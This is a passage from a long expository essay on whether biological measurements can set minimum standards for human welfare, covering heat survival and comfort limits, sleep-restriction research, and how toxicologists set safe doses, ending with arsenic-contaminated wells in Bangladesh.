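The factor *k* increases with wind. If the skin is at 35°C, the difference between skin and wet-bulb temperature is 10 degrees at a wet-bulb temperature of 25°C but only 1 degree at 34°C, so *k* would have to be ten times as large to remove the same 100 watts. At 35°C the difference is zero, so no amount of wind or water removes heat, and the body stores all the heat it produces.

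Letting the skin get hotter does not seem to make greater heat survivable. Sherwood and Huber cite evidence that core temperature reaches a lethal 42 to 43°C when the skin reaches 37 to 38°C, even in fit people who are used to heat. Allowing for the heat people can store over a few hours, they put the limit for a six-hour peak close to 35°C, though possibly a degree or two off. Vanos, Guzman-Echavarria and colleagues (2023) estimate in *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* that six hours at that limit would bring core temperature to between 48 and 50°C. Death is almost certain at 43°C, which a person would reach after about three hours.

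People's ability to live in both deserts and rainforests is poor evidence that they could adapt to much more heat than they face now. Sherwood and Huber found that the worst days in these places have similar wet-bulb temperatures, because deserts are hotter but drier. In most of the world, the highest wet-bulb temperature of the year was only a few degrees below the global maximum of about 31°C, although later researchers found a few hourly readings above 35°C.

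Sherwood and Huber knew that their limit was generous, because it applies to someone who is naked, resting, out of the sun, doused with water and in gale-force wind.

### Trials in heated chambers

*Evaluating the 35°C wet-bulb temperature adaptability threshold for young, healthy subjects* (Vecellio, Wolf and colleagues, 2021) was the first study to test the limit on people. At Pennsylvania State University, 24 healthy adults aged 18 to 34 each swallowed a capsule that transmitted their core temperature. They then pedalled a stationary bicycle in a chamber, wearing a T-shirt and shorts, with about the effort of everyday activities. After half an hour, the researchers began raising either the temperature or the humidity in small steps every five minutes. Core temperature stayed nearly level until the body could no longer lose heat as fast as it gained it. The researchers took the point where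 core temperature began to rise as the limit.

In humid air at 36 to 40°C, this happened at an average wet-bulb temperature of 30.6°C. In dry air at 44 to 51°C, it happened at 26 to 28°C. It happened to every volunteer before the wet-bulb temperature reached 35°C. In the driest trials, the air delivered about 77 watts of heat per square metre of skin, compared with almost none in the humid trials at 36°C, yet the volunteers did not sweat significantly more. *Why not 35°C?* (Vecellio, Huber and Kenney, 2024) adds that skin temperatures at the limit were between 36 and 38.5°C, above the 35°C that the theory assumed. Clothes also slow evaporation, and sweating levels off as the body gets hotter.

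Age lowers the limit further. Wolf, Cottle and colleagues (2023), in *Heat stress vulnerability and critical environmental limits for older adults*, compared 51 young adults with 49 people whose average age was 71. At 38°C, the young adults could keep a steady body temperature during light activity until humidity reached about 60%, and the older group until it reached 46%. In the driest air, the limit was 49°C for the young adults and 43°C for the older group. The older volunteers sweated less, which matters most in dry heat because sweat evaporates freely there. When they sat still, their limit in the driest air rose to 46°C.

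Conditions in these trials changed every few minutes, so it was unclear whether the upturn marked a real boundary. In *Validating new limits for human thermoregulation*, Meade, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) tested this with 12 volunteers in Ottawa. They raised the humidity in steps and found the upturn at a wet-bulb temperature of about 32.3°C. Each volunteer then returned for two sessions of up to nine hours on separate days, one at about 33.7°C and the other at about 30.9°C. Above the limit, core temperature rose continuously, fast enough to reach the level of heat stroke (40.2°C) within ten hours. The University of Ottawa's *New study validates lower limits of human heat tolerance* reports that many volunteers could not finish the nine hours.

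Core temperature also rose below the limit, but so slowly that heat stroke would have taken more than a day. The upturn therefore marks a change from slow to fast overheating, and conditions just below it are not safe indefinitely. This would matter to someone in a flat that never cools down, though it may not matter much in a heatwave with cooler nights.

### Staying alive for six hours

None of these experiments could measure a lethal limit, for obvious reasons. Vanos and colleagues modelled it instead. They calculated which conditions would raise core temperature from 37 to 43°C within three or six hours, using realistic sweat rates for young women and for women over 65. For six hours in the shade they obtained:

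| Relative humidity | Young: air temperature | Young: wet-bulb | Over 65: air temperature | Over 65: wet-bulb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53.2°C | 25.8°C | 46.4°C | 21.9°C |
| 25% | 49.9°C | 31.3°C | 45.4°C | 27.8°C |
| 50% | 43.3°C | 33.6°C | 42.1°C | 32.6°C |
| 100% | 34.3°C | 34.3°C | 34.0°C | 34.0°C |

In saturated air, the limit is within about a degree of Sherwood and Huber's wet-bulb temperature of 35°C. In very dry air, it is 9 degrees lower than theirs for the young and 13 degrees lower for the old, because people would have to sweat faster than they can to survive at 35°C. These figures cover only deaths from heat stroke. Heat also kills people through heart and kidney failure, often well before their core temperature reaches 43°C, so the true limits are probably lower.

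A model from the US Army's research institute for environmental medicine shows the same dependence on humidity. *Validation of livability environmental limits to heat and humidity* (Xu, Rioux and colleagues, 2024) calls conditions livable if core temperature stays below about 38°C for six hours. For minimal activity, the limit on air temperature ranged from 34°C at 95% humidity to 50°C at 5% humidity.

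One revision raised the estimated limit. Kearney, Mitchell and Maloney (2026), in *HomoTherm*, point out that the Vanos model holds the skin at 35°C, whereas real skin warms up and can then lose heat to air that would no longer cool skin at 35°C. They compared four models of a naked person in a light breeze. When the person could sweat enough, the limit of survival was a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C in the Vanos model and above 37°C in the three models that let the skin warm up. This is a reasonable correction to the theory, but we can infer little from it about ordinary people in heatwaves, because the modelled person is undressed, sweats freely, and may survive with a core temperature only just short of lethal.

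As a limit for keeping a steady body temperature, 35°C is clearly too high, by about 4 degrees in humid air and up to 9 in dry air for healthy young people. It may be about right as a limit for surviving six hours in humid air under ideal conditions. The limit for keeping a steady temperature matters more for a biological floor, because people come to serious harm well before they die of heat. Sherwood and Huber's physics was sound, but it could only supply an upper bound. To find where bodies fail, researchers had to measure how much people sweat and how hot their skin gets.

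Those measurements also show that no single temperature can serve as the limit. Marino argues for "critical combinations" of humidity, air temperature, wind, radiation and activity. The same person's limit can change within two weeks, because people who are repeatedly exposed to heat begin to sweat earlier and more heavily, and lose some of this adaptation after they leave the heat. The Penn State volunteers all lived in the temperate climate of central Pennsylvania, so people in Dhaka or Phoenix might tolerate more heat. A usable heat limit would depend on a person's age and activity, as the equations for energy requirements do.

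A survival limit for cold is even harder to express as an air temperature than one for heat. The body can burn more fuel to keep warm, and clothing protects people better against cold than against humid heat, so the danger of cold depends heavily on food, clothing and shelter.

### Predicting comfort from the heat balance

Thermal comfort is a much more direct test of whether biology reveals preferences, because comfort is a matter of what people report. The Danish engineer P. O. Fanger developed the standard model around 1970, after asking people in climate chambers how warm they felt. His scale runs from −3 (cold) through 0 (neutral) to +3 (hot), and the model predicts the average vote of a large group:

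predicted mean vote = (0.303 × e^(−0.036*M*) + 0.028) × *L*

*M* is again the heat a person produces, this time in watts per square metre of skin. *L* is that heat minus the heat the person would lose to the room if their skin temperature and sweating were at comfortable levels. Calculating *L* requires the air temperature, the temperature of surrounding surfaces, air speed, humidity, activity and clothing. For someone sitting quietly, *M* is about 58 and the bracket comes to 0.065, so a surplus of 15 watts per square metre moves the average vote from "neutral" to "slightly warm".

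*How hot is too hot for people?* (Filingeri and Koch Esteves, 2025) gives the example of a healthy young adult sitting in still air at 50% humidity, wearing trousers and a long-sleeved shirt. The model predicts that this person would rate the temperature as neutral at 26°C and slightly warm at 27°C. By this standard, the room stops being comfortable about 17°C below the temperature that would kill a young person in six hours at the same humidity.

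Fanger's model predicts comfort too poorly in real buildings to replace asking the occupants. *Analysis of the accuracy on PMV–PPD model using the ASHRAE Global Thermal Comfort Database II* (Cheung, Schiavon and colleagues, 2019) compared the model's predictions with votes from buildings around the world and found that it gave the right point on the scale only 34% of the time. Some of this error is unsurprising, since Fanger designed the model for the average of a group and not for individuals. He also tested mainly healthy college students in steady conditions, and Filingeri and Koch Esteves note that the results do not carry over well to older or ill people. Even at its best, the model depends on elicitation, because physics gives the surplus of heat but only people's votes could show how much surplus feels "slightly warm".

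### How much comfort depends on the weather outside

Richard de Dear and Gail Brager proposed a different model in the 1990s. They treated the occupants of a building as people who change their clothes, open windows and get used to their climate, and they related the indoor temperature that people found comfortable to the average temperature outdoors. For naturally ventilated buildings the result is approximately:

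comfortable indoor temperature = 17.8 + 0.31 × mean outdoor temperature

With an outdoor mean of 10°C, this gives 17.8 + 3.1 = 20.9°C. With an outdoor mean of 30°C, it gives 17.8 + 9.3 = 27.1°C, which is too warm for the seated person in the previous example.

The slope of 0.31 is a rough measure of how much local conditions matter. It would be zero if everyone liked the same temperature, and one if people liked whatever temperature they had outside. At 0.31, a difference of 20 degrees outdoors moves the comfortable temperature by only about 6. The American building standard that uses this formula treats temperatures within 3.5 degrees of the comfortable one as acceptable to 80% of occupants, so the acceptable range is 17.4 to 24.4°C in the cooler place and 23.6 to 30.6°C in the warmer one. A room at 24°C is just inside both ranges, but about 3 degrees from the ideal in each place.

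Learned taste explains at most part of the slope. Some of it arises because people in hot places wear less and use fans, both of which Fanger's model already allows for. Some of the rest is bodily, since regular exposure to heat improves sweating. Some may be resignation, if people who cannot afford air conditioning stop expecting a cool room. The votes alone cannot separate these influences. The difference matters because a person who has got used to 27°C may not want a cooler room, while a person who has stopped expecting one might be glad of it.

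### Where people settle and how they heat their homes

A few researchers have looked for human temperature preferences without asking anyone, by studying where people live, as ecologists do with other species. In *Future of the human climate niche*, Chi Xu and colleagues (2020) mapped where people have lived over the past 6,000 years. Although people could have spread across a wide range of climates, they have concentrated in places with a mean annual temperature of about 11 to 15°C. A smaller concentration, at roughly 20 to 25°C, is largely in the Indian monsoon region.

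Indoor behaviour suggests that people don't like 13°C, since few who can choose would keep a living room at that temperature. Food is a better explanation for the settlement pattern. Xu and colleagues report that crops and livestock do best in much the same band, and for most of the past 6,000 years nearly everyone lived close to where their food grew. The monsoon peak also fits this explanation, because heavy summer rain supports dense farming populations in much warmer places. Xu and colleagues see a more fundamental limit, partly because countries' non-agricultural output also peaks at similar temperatures. That might reflect how heat affects people's physical ability to work, which still wouldn't show what temperatures they enjoy. Settlement patterns show where many people could make a living, and many of them had no practical choice about where to live.

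People have more of a real choice in how they heat and cool their homes. In *Human indoor climate preferences approximate specific geographies*, Just and colleagues (2019) collected temperature and humidity records from 37 homes across the United States and compared them with outdoor climates in about 67,000 grid cells covering the world's land. On average, conditions in the homes were most similar to the outdoor climate of west central Kenya. Indoor temperatures also largely matched the range in which humans and other primates can keep a steady body temperature with little effort.

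This evidence is too thin to show that people recreate the climate in which their ancestors evolved, or that they evolved to like about 75°F (24°C). With 67,000 places to compare, one of them was bound to be the closest match. The sample was also small and came from a single rich country, where building standards and energy bills influence thermostat settings. The match could also arise without an inherited preference for Africa's climate, because a lightly dressed person sitting still is in heat balance somewhere in the low to mid twenties Celsius, and would be even if our species had evolved elsewhere.

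### What people notice, and what kills them

People usually feel warm well before heat endangers them. At 50% humidity, a seated person begins to feel warm at about 27°C, whereas a young adult doing light activity can hold a steady core temperature up to about 40°C. Between those temperatures, people slow down, look for shade, take off a layer or have a drink. Filingeri and Koch Esteves describe such behaviour as the first line of defence against heat. For most people, then, asking them or watching what they do would reveal their preference long before the temperature reached a biological limit.

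The exceptions are mostly among the people most at risk. Ageing and some illnesses alter how people perceive temperature, so older people may have both less warning and a lower survival limit. Vanos and colleagues list homelessness, physical disability and mental illness among the leading risk factors for death in heatwaves. Most of these make it hard to recognise or escape the danger, and they give no reason to think that the victims preferred to stay in the heat. Labourers who work through a hot afternoon are a harder case, because they may know the risk and need the wages. Sauna users seek out air far hotter than any limit in the table, but they stay for minutes and can leave when they like.

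The effect of ordinary warmth on deaths also depends on place. Epidemiologists compare a city's daily deaths with its outdoor temperature to find the temperature at which the fewest people die. Vecellio and colleagues note in *Why not 35°C?* that this temperature varies with latitude and with the local annual average temperature. They take this as a sign that long exposure to heat gives some protection. Buildings, working hours and the age of the population could also explain part of the pattern. Whatever the causes, the safest outdoor temperature in one city would be a poor minimum standard for another, and geographical differences in comfort votes are unlikely to be only a matter of attitude.

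People everywhere regulate their core temperature near 37°C, and almost nobody survives a core temperature of 43°C. A floor based on core temperature could therefore be nearly the same for everyone, although the weather that threatens it would differ with age, activity and acclimatisation. Suppose a woman of 71 and her granddaughter are doing light housework in a flat at 38°C and 50% humidity. By the Penn State averages, the grandmother's core temperature is rising and the granddaughter's is not. We can safely presume that the grandmother would want a cooler flat. Whether she would prefer 21°C or 27°C depends a good deal on where she has lived, and the easiest way to find out is to ask her.

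## Sleep loss that people fail to notice

People can usually tell when they are hungry, too hot or sleepy. But after a week or two of short nights, how sleepy they feel is a poor guide to how much their attention has suffered. The case for measuring a need instead of asking about it is therefore stronger for sleep than for food or heat. The need for sleep is also harder to measure, because scientists have not settled what sleep does.

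### Estimating a requirement from what goes wrong

Sleep has no equivalent of the steady weight that shows a healthy adult is eating enough. Van Dongen and Dinges (2005), in *Sleep, Circadian Rhythms, and Psychomotor Vigilance*, concede that researchers do not fully understand its functions. What researchers can do is observe what happens when people go without it:

- *Performance under restriction.* Volunteers spend fewer hours in bed than usual, and researchers look for the amount at which attention or memory starts to deteriorate.
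- *Recovery sleep.* After a period of short nights, researchers measure how volunteers sleep when they get the chance, and how long they take to return to normal.
- *Health outcomes.* Epidemiologists compare illness and death among people who sleep for different lengths of time.

These methods can give different results for the same short nights. *Changes in sleep architecture during recurrent cycles of sleep restriction* reports that young adults' sleep stages returned to normal within one or two nights of eight hours in bed, and found little evidence that the drive to sleep had built up over the short nights before. By that measure, a weekend would be enough to catch up, but attention seems to take longer to recover. In the experiment described below, two such nights only partly restored it.

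### How a panel arrived at seven hours

*Recommended amount of sleep for a healthy adult* recommends that adults aged 18 to 60 regularly sleep seven or more hours a night for the best health. Watson, Badr and colleagues (2015) wrote it for the American Academy of Sleep Medicine and the Sleep Research Society. The US National Sleep Foundation recommends seven to nine hours up to the age of 64 and seven to eight after that, according to *The Global Problem of Insufficient Sleep and Its Serious Public Health Implications*.

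The panel explained its method in a longer paper, *Joint Consensus Statement of the American Academy of Sleep Medicine and Sleep Research Society* (2015). Fifteen experts narrowed 5,314 publications to 311. They rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they agreed that each amount of sleep was associated with optimal health, using one-hour bands from under five hours to ten or more. They rated each band separately for nine areas, including heart disease, mental health and pain. The experts voted first without talking to each other, again after a meeting, and a third time on overall health. A median score of 7 or more counted as agreement.

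The seven-hour figure is a group judgement based on uneven evidence. Watson and colleagues thought the evidence on mental performance might be the strongest, since much of it came from experiments. The research on heart disease mostly relied on self-reported sleep. Most of those studies linked sleeping less than six hours to disease, but only a few found a link for six to seven hours. Seven hours is a target, like a recommended vitamin intake, and the biological minimum would probably be lower, perhaps nearer six.

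### Why death rates do not reveal a requirement

In large surveys, death rates tend to be lowest among people who report sleeping seven to eight hours, and higher among those who sleep less or more. This U-shaped curve doesn't establish how much sleep people need, because illness can affect both how long they sleep and how soon they die. Watson and colleagues found only one study that had looked at the relationship in healthy people. It found no link between sleep and mortality in that group, only in people whose health was already poor. The panel set no upper limit on sleep, and Watson told the trade magazine Sleep Review that long sleep is more likely to reflect chronic illness than to cause it.

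Even if illness played no part, the curve would not show how much sleep any one person needs. Suppose half of a population needs six hours and half needs eight, and each person's risk rises with the square of the gap between the sleep they get and the sleep they need. If the hours people sleep are unrelated to the hours they need, the average risk is (0 + 4) / 2 = 2 among those who sleep six hours, (1 + 1) / 2 = 1 among those who sleep seven, and 2 again among those who sleep eight. The curve is lowest at seven hours, which is the wrong amount for everyone. If everyone instead slept exactly as long as they needed, the curve would be flat, even though half the population needed two more hours than the other half.

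### Two weeks of short nights

Hans Van Dongen, David Dinges and colleagues published the best-known sleep restriction experiment in 2003. Van Dongen and Dinges report that 34 healthy young adults lived in a laboratory for 20 days. After three days of settling in and baseline tests, the researchers randomly assigned them to four, six or eight hours in bed per night for 14 nights. The four-hour and six-hour groups had 13 people each, and the eight-hour control group had 8. All of them then had three nights of eight hours in bed. In a separate part of the study, 13 men stayed awake for 88 hours.

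The volunteers took a battery of tests every two hours while awake. In one test, they responded as fast as possible to a repeated signal for ten minutes, and the researchers counted any response that took half a second or longer as a lapse. Lapses stayed rare in the eight-hour group, increased over the two weeks in the six-hour group, and increased faster in the four-hour group. By the end, the six-hour group had as many lapses as people who had missed one whole night of sleep, and the four-hour group had as many as people who had missed two. People often confuse these two results, but *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?* (2026), a review by the scheduling-software company Soon, separates them.

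The volunteers also rated their own sleepiness, and these ratings rose quickly at first and then nearly levelled off. According to Soon, two weeks of four or six hours in bed raised them by about one point on a standard scale, whereas three days without sleep raised them by more than two. The ratings of the four-hour and six-hour groups did not differ significantly, although the four-hour group was performing much worse. The researchers concluded that the volunteers were largely unaware of their growing impairment.

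Another test suggests how people might miss the effects of sleep loss. Practice makes people better at adding and subtracting quickly, and the eight-hour group improved steadily. The four-hour group hardly improved until its first recovery night, but its scores did not fall either. Van Dongen and Dinges point out that without the eight-hour group as a control, the researchers could have concluded that short nights did no harm. A sleepy person at work has no such comparison, and may reasonably take steady performance as a sign of being fine.

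The researchers found that they could predict lapses from time spent awake beyond about 15.84 hours at a stretch. Ignoring the time it takes to fall asleep, the total excess for each group was roughly:

- six hours in bed: 14 × (18 − 15.84) = 30 hours
- four hours in bed: 14 × (20 − 15.84) = 58 hours
- no sleep: 88 − 15.84 = 72 hours

This explains why the sleepless men did at least as badly as the four-hour group, even though they lost only about 23 hours of sleep, much less than the four-hour group lost over two weeks.

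Subtracting 15.84 from 24 gives an average requirement of 8.16 hours of sleep. Soon reports a standard deviation between people of 3.58 hours. If that figure were right and needs followed a bell curve, about one person in six would need more than 11.7 hours, which is hard to believe. The estimate of the spread is probably unreliable, and the average is not a safe guide for any individual.

### Later experiments on felt and measured impairment

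Most, but not all, later studies support the finding that sleepiness levels off. *Total sleep time, sleep efficiency, and next day subjective sleepiness* compares several of them and describes a clear jump after the first short night, followed in most cases by a modest rise. In one exception, sleepiness hardly changed after the first night of six hours in bed but rose strongly from the second. In *Differential Kinetics in Alteration and Recovery of Cognitive Processes*, average sleepiness on another scale rose from 3.2 before restriction to 4.7 after four nights, and was still 4.7 after seven.

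It is less certain that performance keeps declining when sleep is moderately restricted. In an experiment that Soon recounts, also from 2003, Gregory Belenky and colleagues had 66 volunteers spend three, five, seven or nine hours in bed each night for a week. Reactions in the five-hour and seven-hour groups slowed, then seemed to level off, and only the three-hour group kept getting worse. A week may have been too short to show whether the other groups would also keep declining. *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction* found that lapses increased about as fast in the second week as in the first with 6.5 hours a night, and more than twice as fast with five hours.

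People who sleep too little still know that they are tired. In a field study, *Sleepiness and Fatigue as Consequences of Cumulative Sleep Restriction*, people scored 11 on a daytime sleepiness scale when they slept less and 4.2 when they slept normally. But people seem to lose track of how much worse they are getting.

Sleep loss makes it harder to learn what a person wants than a vitamin deficiency does. Someone short of thiamine has no opinion about their thiamine level, but someone who has had ten short nights will sincerely say that they are coping. Watching when they go to bed is no better than asking, because they choose their bedtime by the same unreliable feeling. A record of their hours in bed could be more informative, but it can only indicate that they are probably impaired. Inferring a preference from it requires assuming that they would rather not be impaired, which seems safe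 for someone about to drive, though the experiment did not test it.

### Half an hour more in Chennai

If short sleep impairs people without their noticing, more sleep should help even those who have not asked for it. Pedro Bessone and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in 2021. They hired 452 low-income adults in Chennai, India, to do data entry for a month. Wrist motion sensors showed that they slept about 5.5 hours a night, although they spent about 8 hours in bed. For three weeks, the researchers gave some of them advice, encouragement and items such as eye masks and earplugs, and paid some of them to sleep longer.

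The treated participants slept 27 minutes more each night, mostly by staying in bed longer. The researchers detected no effect on productivity, cognition, decision-making or wellbeing, although experts they surveyed had predicted gains. The treated participants also worked slightly fewer hours. Short afternoon naps at the workplace did improve productivity, attention and psychological wellbeing, but they took time away from paid work. The average gain across all outcomes was small, at 0.12 standard deviations.

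Poor sleep quality could explain why the extra night sleep had so little effect. Participants' sleep was broken, and they were asleep for only 5.5 of their 8 hours in bed (69%), about as little as people with insomnia or sleep apnoea. The naps took place somewhere quieter. *Sleep patterns, sociodemographic correlates, and their association with economic preferences* recorded an average of 6.4 hours of good-quality sleep among farmers near Bengaluru, who face less noise, light and crowding than the urban poor. The trial could not test this explanation directly, because the treatment lengthened people's sleep without making it less broken.

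The benefit may also have been smaller than the experts expected. They had little direct evidence and were extrapolating from laboratory studies, which usually cut two to four hours a night from the sleep of people who are used to sleeping well, and measure the damage with a dull task that is very sensitive to sleepiness. Adding 27 minutes to the nights of people who have slept badly for years is a different intervention. Watson and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knew how far people adapt to short sleep over time, and their panel dropped job performance from its outcomes because too few studies had measured it.

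The success of the naps is some evidence against the idea that these workers had simply adapted, since people who aren't short of sleep should gain less from a nap. It is consistent with poor sleep at night, though a nap may also help because it comes just before the work. Van Dongen and Dinges explain that the pressure to sleep falls fastest at the start of sleep, so a short sleep can do a surprising amount of good. In their experiments, a two-hour nap every 12 hours greatly reduced lapses in men who otherwise stayed awake for 88 hours.

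The Chennai results give little reason to doubt that people need sleep, but more reason to doubt that a minimum should be set in hours. Under a rule that everyone should have eight hours in bed, these workers would have counted as having enough. A rule based on hours asleep would have revealed the shortage, but partly reducing it brought them no benefit that the researchers could find.

### Differences between people and between countries

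In 2015, Gandhi Yetish and colleagues found that adults in three societies without electricity slept no more than people in industrial societies. They used motion sensors to measure sleep among the Hadza of Tanzania, the San of Namibia and the Tsimane of Bolivia. Group averages ranged from 5.7 to 7.1 hours a night, and people usually stayed up for several hours after sunset. These findings cast doubt on the plausible idea that electric light and late-night entertainment have created an evolutionary mismatch, in which modern people sleep much less than their ancestors did.

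These figures look misleadingly low next to survey answers, because people who report their sleep often count time spent lying awake. Volunteers in the Van Dongen experiment slept for only about seven of their eight hours in bed. People without electricity may also sleep less than they need, since cold, insects and crying babies can shorten their nights. Still, the study makes it harder to argue that eight or nine hours is the natural amount of sleep for humans.

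Average sleep also varies between countries. *Healthy sleep durations appear to vary across cultures* (Ou, Lou and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 4,933 people in 20 countries about their sleep and health. Averages ranged from 6 hours 18 minutes in Japan to 7 hours 52 minutes in France, and countries with shorter sleep were not significantly less healthy. The paper also combined 353 national averages from 14 earlier investigations and found no sign that shorter-sleeping countries had more heart disease or diabetes, or shorter lives. They did have less obesity, although within a country, people who sleep less are usually more likely to be obese.

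Within each of the 20 countries, health was best at a middle amount of sleep, which varied by country. People who slept closer to the amount they thought their culture considered ideal also reported better health. Steven Heine, the senior author, concluded in UBC's *What's a healthy amount of sleep?* (2025) that recommendations should take cultural norms into account.

That conclusion seems premature. Each country contributed only about 250 people from an online panel, so the estimates of the healthiest amount of sleep are imprecise, and they did not reliably follow how long people in each country slept. Healthy people may also find it easier to keep normal hours. Participants rated their own health, and those who see short nights as normal may rate it accordingly, much as people can stop wanting what they cannot get. In all 20 countries, average sleep was shorter than the amount associated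 with the best health, which is hard to explain by culture alone.

Genes account for 31 to 55% of the variation in sleep duration in twin studies, according to Watson and colleagues. In some families, members sleep very little from childhood without apparent harm. In 2009, Ying-Hui Fu and colleagues described a mother and daughter who slept a little over six hours and shared a rare mutation in a gene called DEC2. Researchers have since linked other mutations to short sleep. But when geneticists looked for several of these mutations in a large British database, the carriers did not clearly sleep less than other people, so the mutations may have less effect than the first families suggested. People who thrive on five hours are probably rare, and those who wrongly think they do underestimate how hard it is to tell the difference.

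People also differ in how badly a lost night affects them. Van Dongen and Dinges describe 19 adults who twice stayed awake for 36 hours, at least two weeks apart. Some hardly deteriorated while others did very badly, and each person's results were similar both times. Stable differences between people accounted for 67.5% of the variation in attention. Performance when rested only weakly predicted performance after sleep loss, so an employer or a doctor could not easily have identified the vulnerable people beforehand.

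### What people give up sleep for

Few adults consistently sleep the recommended amount. *Allowing time for 8+ hours of sleep* cites a study that used mattress sensors to follow more than 67,000 adults for nine months. Only 15% of them slept between seven and nine hours on at least five nights a week. Some of the others had insomnia, or a job with early shifts and a long commute, so their short nights were hardly a choice and don't show that they preferred to sleep less.

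Other people choose to lose sleep. Van Dongen and Dinges call humans rather unique among species in being able to ignore the body's signals for sleep and do something else. A mother who gets up to feed her baby knows that she will be tired, and would be appalled if someone let the baby cry so that she could rest. A student who stays at a party until three may know just as well how tired they will feel in the morning. But someone who has slept six hours a night for a month and believes they have got used to it underestimates the harm they are weighing against an evening's pleasure.

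This last person would presumably want to know how impaired they are, and might go to bed earlier if they knew. That is much less safe to presume about the mother, who already knows most of what losing sleep does to her. She needs sleep as much as anyone, but at four in the morning she would rather feed the baby than sleep.

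## Poisons that people cannot sense

People who sleep too little at least feel tired. A family can drink arsenic for twenty years without noticing anything wrong with the water.

The senses protect people from some poisons. Many plant toxins taste bitter, and babies spit out bitter things before anyone teaches them to. Rotten meat disgusts most people. Someone who is sick after a meal will often avoid that food for years, even if a virus caused the sickness. These defences work best against poisons that are in food and act within hours, and they are not very accurate. People learn to love coffee despite its bitterness, and survivors of death cap poisoning have said that the mushrooms tasted good.

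Some common hazards give even less warning:

- *Arsenic* has no taste or smell in water, as Columbia Public Health notes, and usually takes years to cause illness.
- *Lead* can taste sweet. The Romans sweetened wine with grape syrup that they boiled down in lead pots.
- *Carbon monoxide* has no smell. The urge to breathe depends mainly on carbon dioxide, so people may not feel breathless even when their blood carries too little oxygen. The headache and nausea that follow are easy to mistake for flu.
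- *Radon*, a radioactive gas, seeps into houses from the ground and can cause lung cancer decades later.

A family that has never heard of radon would live in the same house whether or not the gas had built up in the cellar. Their choice to stay does not show whether they mind the radon, and asking them would not either. A floor would have to come from research on what radon does to the body.

### How toxicologists set a safe dose

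The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calls its estimate of a safe daily intake a reference dose. EPA's *Reference Dose (RfD)* (1993) sets out the method, which usually relies on animals because good data on people are rare:

1. Toxicologists choose the best study and, within it, the harmful effect that appears at the lowest dose.
2. They find the highest dose at which the animals showed no significant harm.
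3. They divide it by 10 because humans may be more sensitive than the animals, and by another 10 because some humans are more sensitive than others.
4. They divide by a further 10 if the study was short. If every dose in the study did harm, they start from the lowest one and divide by 10 again.

Suppose that 5 mg per kilogram of body weight a day is the highest harmless dose in a long study of rats. Then:

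5 / (10 × 10) = 0.05 mg per kg a day

0.05 × 70 = 3.5 mg a day for an adult who weighs 70 kg

Only the 5 comes from the experiment, and even that depends on what toxicologists count as harm. In a hypothetical EPA example, rats receive 1, 5 or 25 mg per kg a day for 90 days. At 25 mg they develop fatty livers. At 5 mg they gain 2% less weight than untreated rats and have raised liver enzymes, neither of which the assessors consider harmful. Stricter assessors would start from 1 mg and set a limit five times lower.

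The assessors raise the divisor from 100 to 1,000 because the study in this example is short, then reduce it to 800 because the groups of rats were large. The reference dose is 5 / 800, or about 0.006 mg per kg a day, which is roughly 0.4 mg a day for a 70 kg adult instead of 3.5 mg.

The factors of 10 are conventions. EPA concedes that the original choice seems to have been "rather arbitrary", although later data gave it some support. EPA uses default values when it lacks suitable data on a particular chemical, according to FEMA, the US disaster agency.

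When a limit is based on the highest harmless dose, a study with few animals can produce a higher "safe" dose because it is more likely to miss an effect. Many toxicologists now prefer a benchmark dose. They fit a curve to the results at all doses and estimate the dose that would harm, say, an extra 10% of the animals, a figure also chosen by convention. They then use the lower end of the statistical range around that estimate, so a small study leads to a stricter limit.

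Like a recommended vitamin intake, a reference dose is a cautious target. The EPA describes it as uncertain by perhaps a factor of ten, and warns against treating every dose below it as safe and every dose above it as harmful. Regulators also consider costs and the wording of the relevant law before setting a legal limit, so one chemical can have several legal limits. A floor meant to mark serious harm would have to allow doses considerably higher than the reference dose.

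### When no dose is known to be safe

This method assumes that some dose is harmless. The EPA assumes this for most kinds of poisoning because the body can compensate for some damage. An organ may lose many cells before it stops working properly. Cancer is different because a few molecular changes in a single cell can start a tumour. In theory, any exposure to a substance that causes such changes adds a small risk.

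Regulators usually estimate that risk by drawing a straight line from the harm seen at high doses down to zero. Suppose 1,000 units of a substance cause one extra cancer per 100 people. The line then predicts one per 100,000 people at a single unit, or ten extra cancers in a city of a million. About 400,000 people in that city would get cancer anyway, so nobody could detect the extra ten.

Critics of the straight-line model argue that cells repair small amounts of damage and that the true number may be zero. Its defenders answer that repair is imperfect and that nobody has found a dose at which the risk disappears. Direct evidence is scarce because detecting an effect one-tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many people. The dispute is sharpest over radiation, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider its reliance on the model.

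A straight line may understate the harm lead does at low doses. In 2005, Bruce Lanphear and colleagues pooled data on 1,333 children. IQ was about 4 points lower at 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood than at 2.4. It fell by only about 2 more points between 10 and 20 micrograms, and by about 1 between 20 and 30. Family circumstances may explain some of this pattern, but it shows no sign of a harmless level, and the World Health Organization (WHO) knows of none.

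Regulators still need numbers to act on. A rule that EPA issued in 2024, with compliance due from January 2026, treats any lead in household dust that a laboratory can measure as a hazard. But contractors who remove lead paint only have to get floors below 5 micrograms per square foot. In October 2025 EPA also withdrew a stricter guideline for soil around homes with several sources of lead, leaving 200 parts per million as the level that prompts further investigation everywhere. These numbers reflect what cleaning can achieve and what it costs, as well as what lead does to children.

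Zero exposure is impossible, since everyone takes in traces of lead and some natural radiation, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. US regulators often aim for an extra lifetime cancer risk between one in 10,000 and one in a million. For the substance in the example above, a risk of one in 10,000 would allow 10 units and a risk of one in a million only 0.1, although the biology is the same.

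### Telling Bangladeshi households about their wells

From the 1970s, Bangladesh's government and aid agencies promoted shallow tube wells, which draw groundwater up a narrow pipe, because ponds and rivers were spreading cholera and other diarrhoeal diseases. The groundwater turned out to contain natural arsenic. WHO's guideline for arsenic in drinking water is 10 micrograms per litre, and Bangladesh's own limit is 50. According to State of the Planet (2025), an estimated 50 million people have drunk water above the WHO guideline.

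Krupoff, Mobarak and van Geen (2020) report in *Evaluating Strategies to Reduce Arsenic Poisoning in South Asia* that by 2005, testers had painted 1.4 million shallow wells red for unsafe and 3.5 million green for safe. Arsenic levels vary a great deal over short distances. Buchmann, Field and colleagues (2019) cite an estimate in *Throwing the Baby out with the Drinking Water* that 88% of contaminated wells are within 100 metres of an uncontaminated one. Neighbours who had been living in much the same way therefore received different test results.

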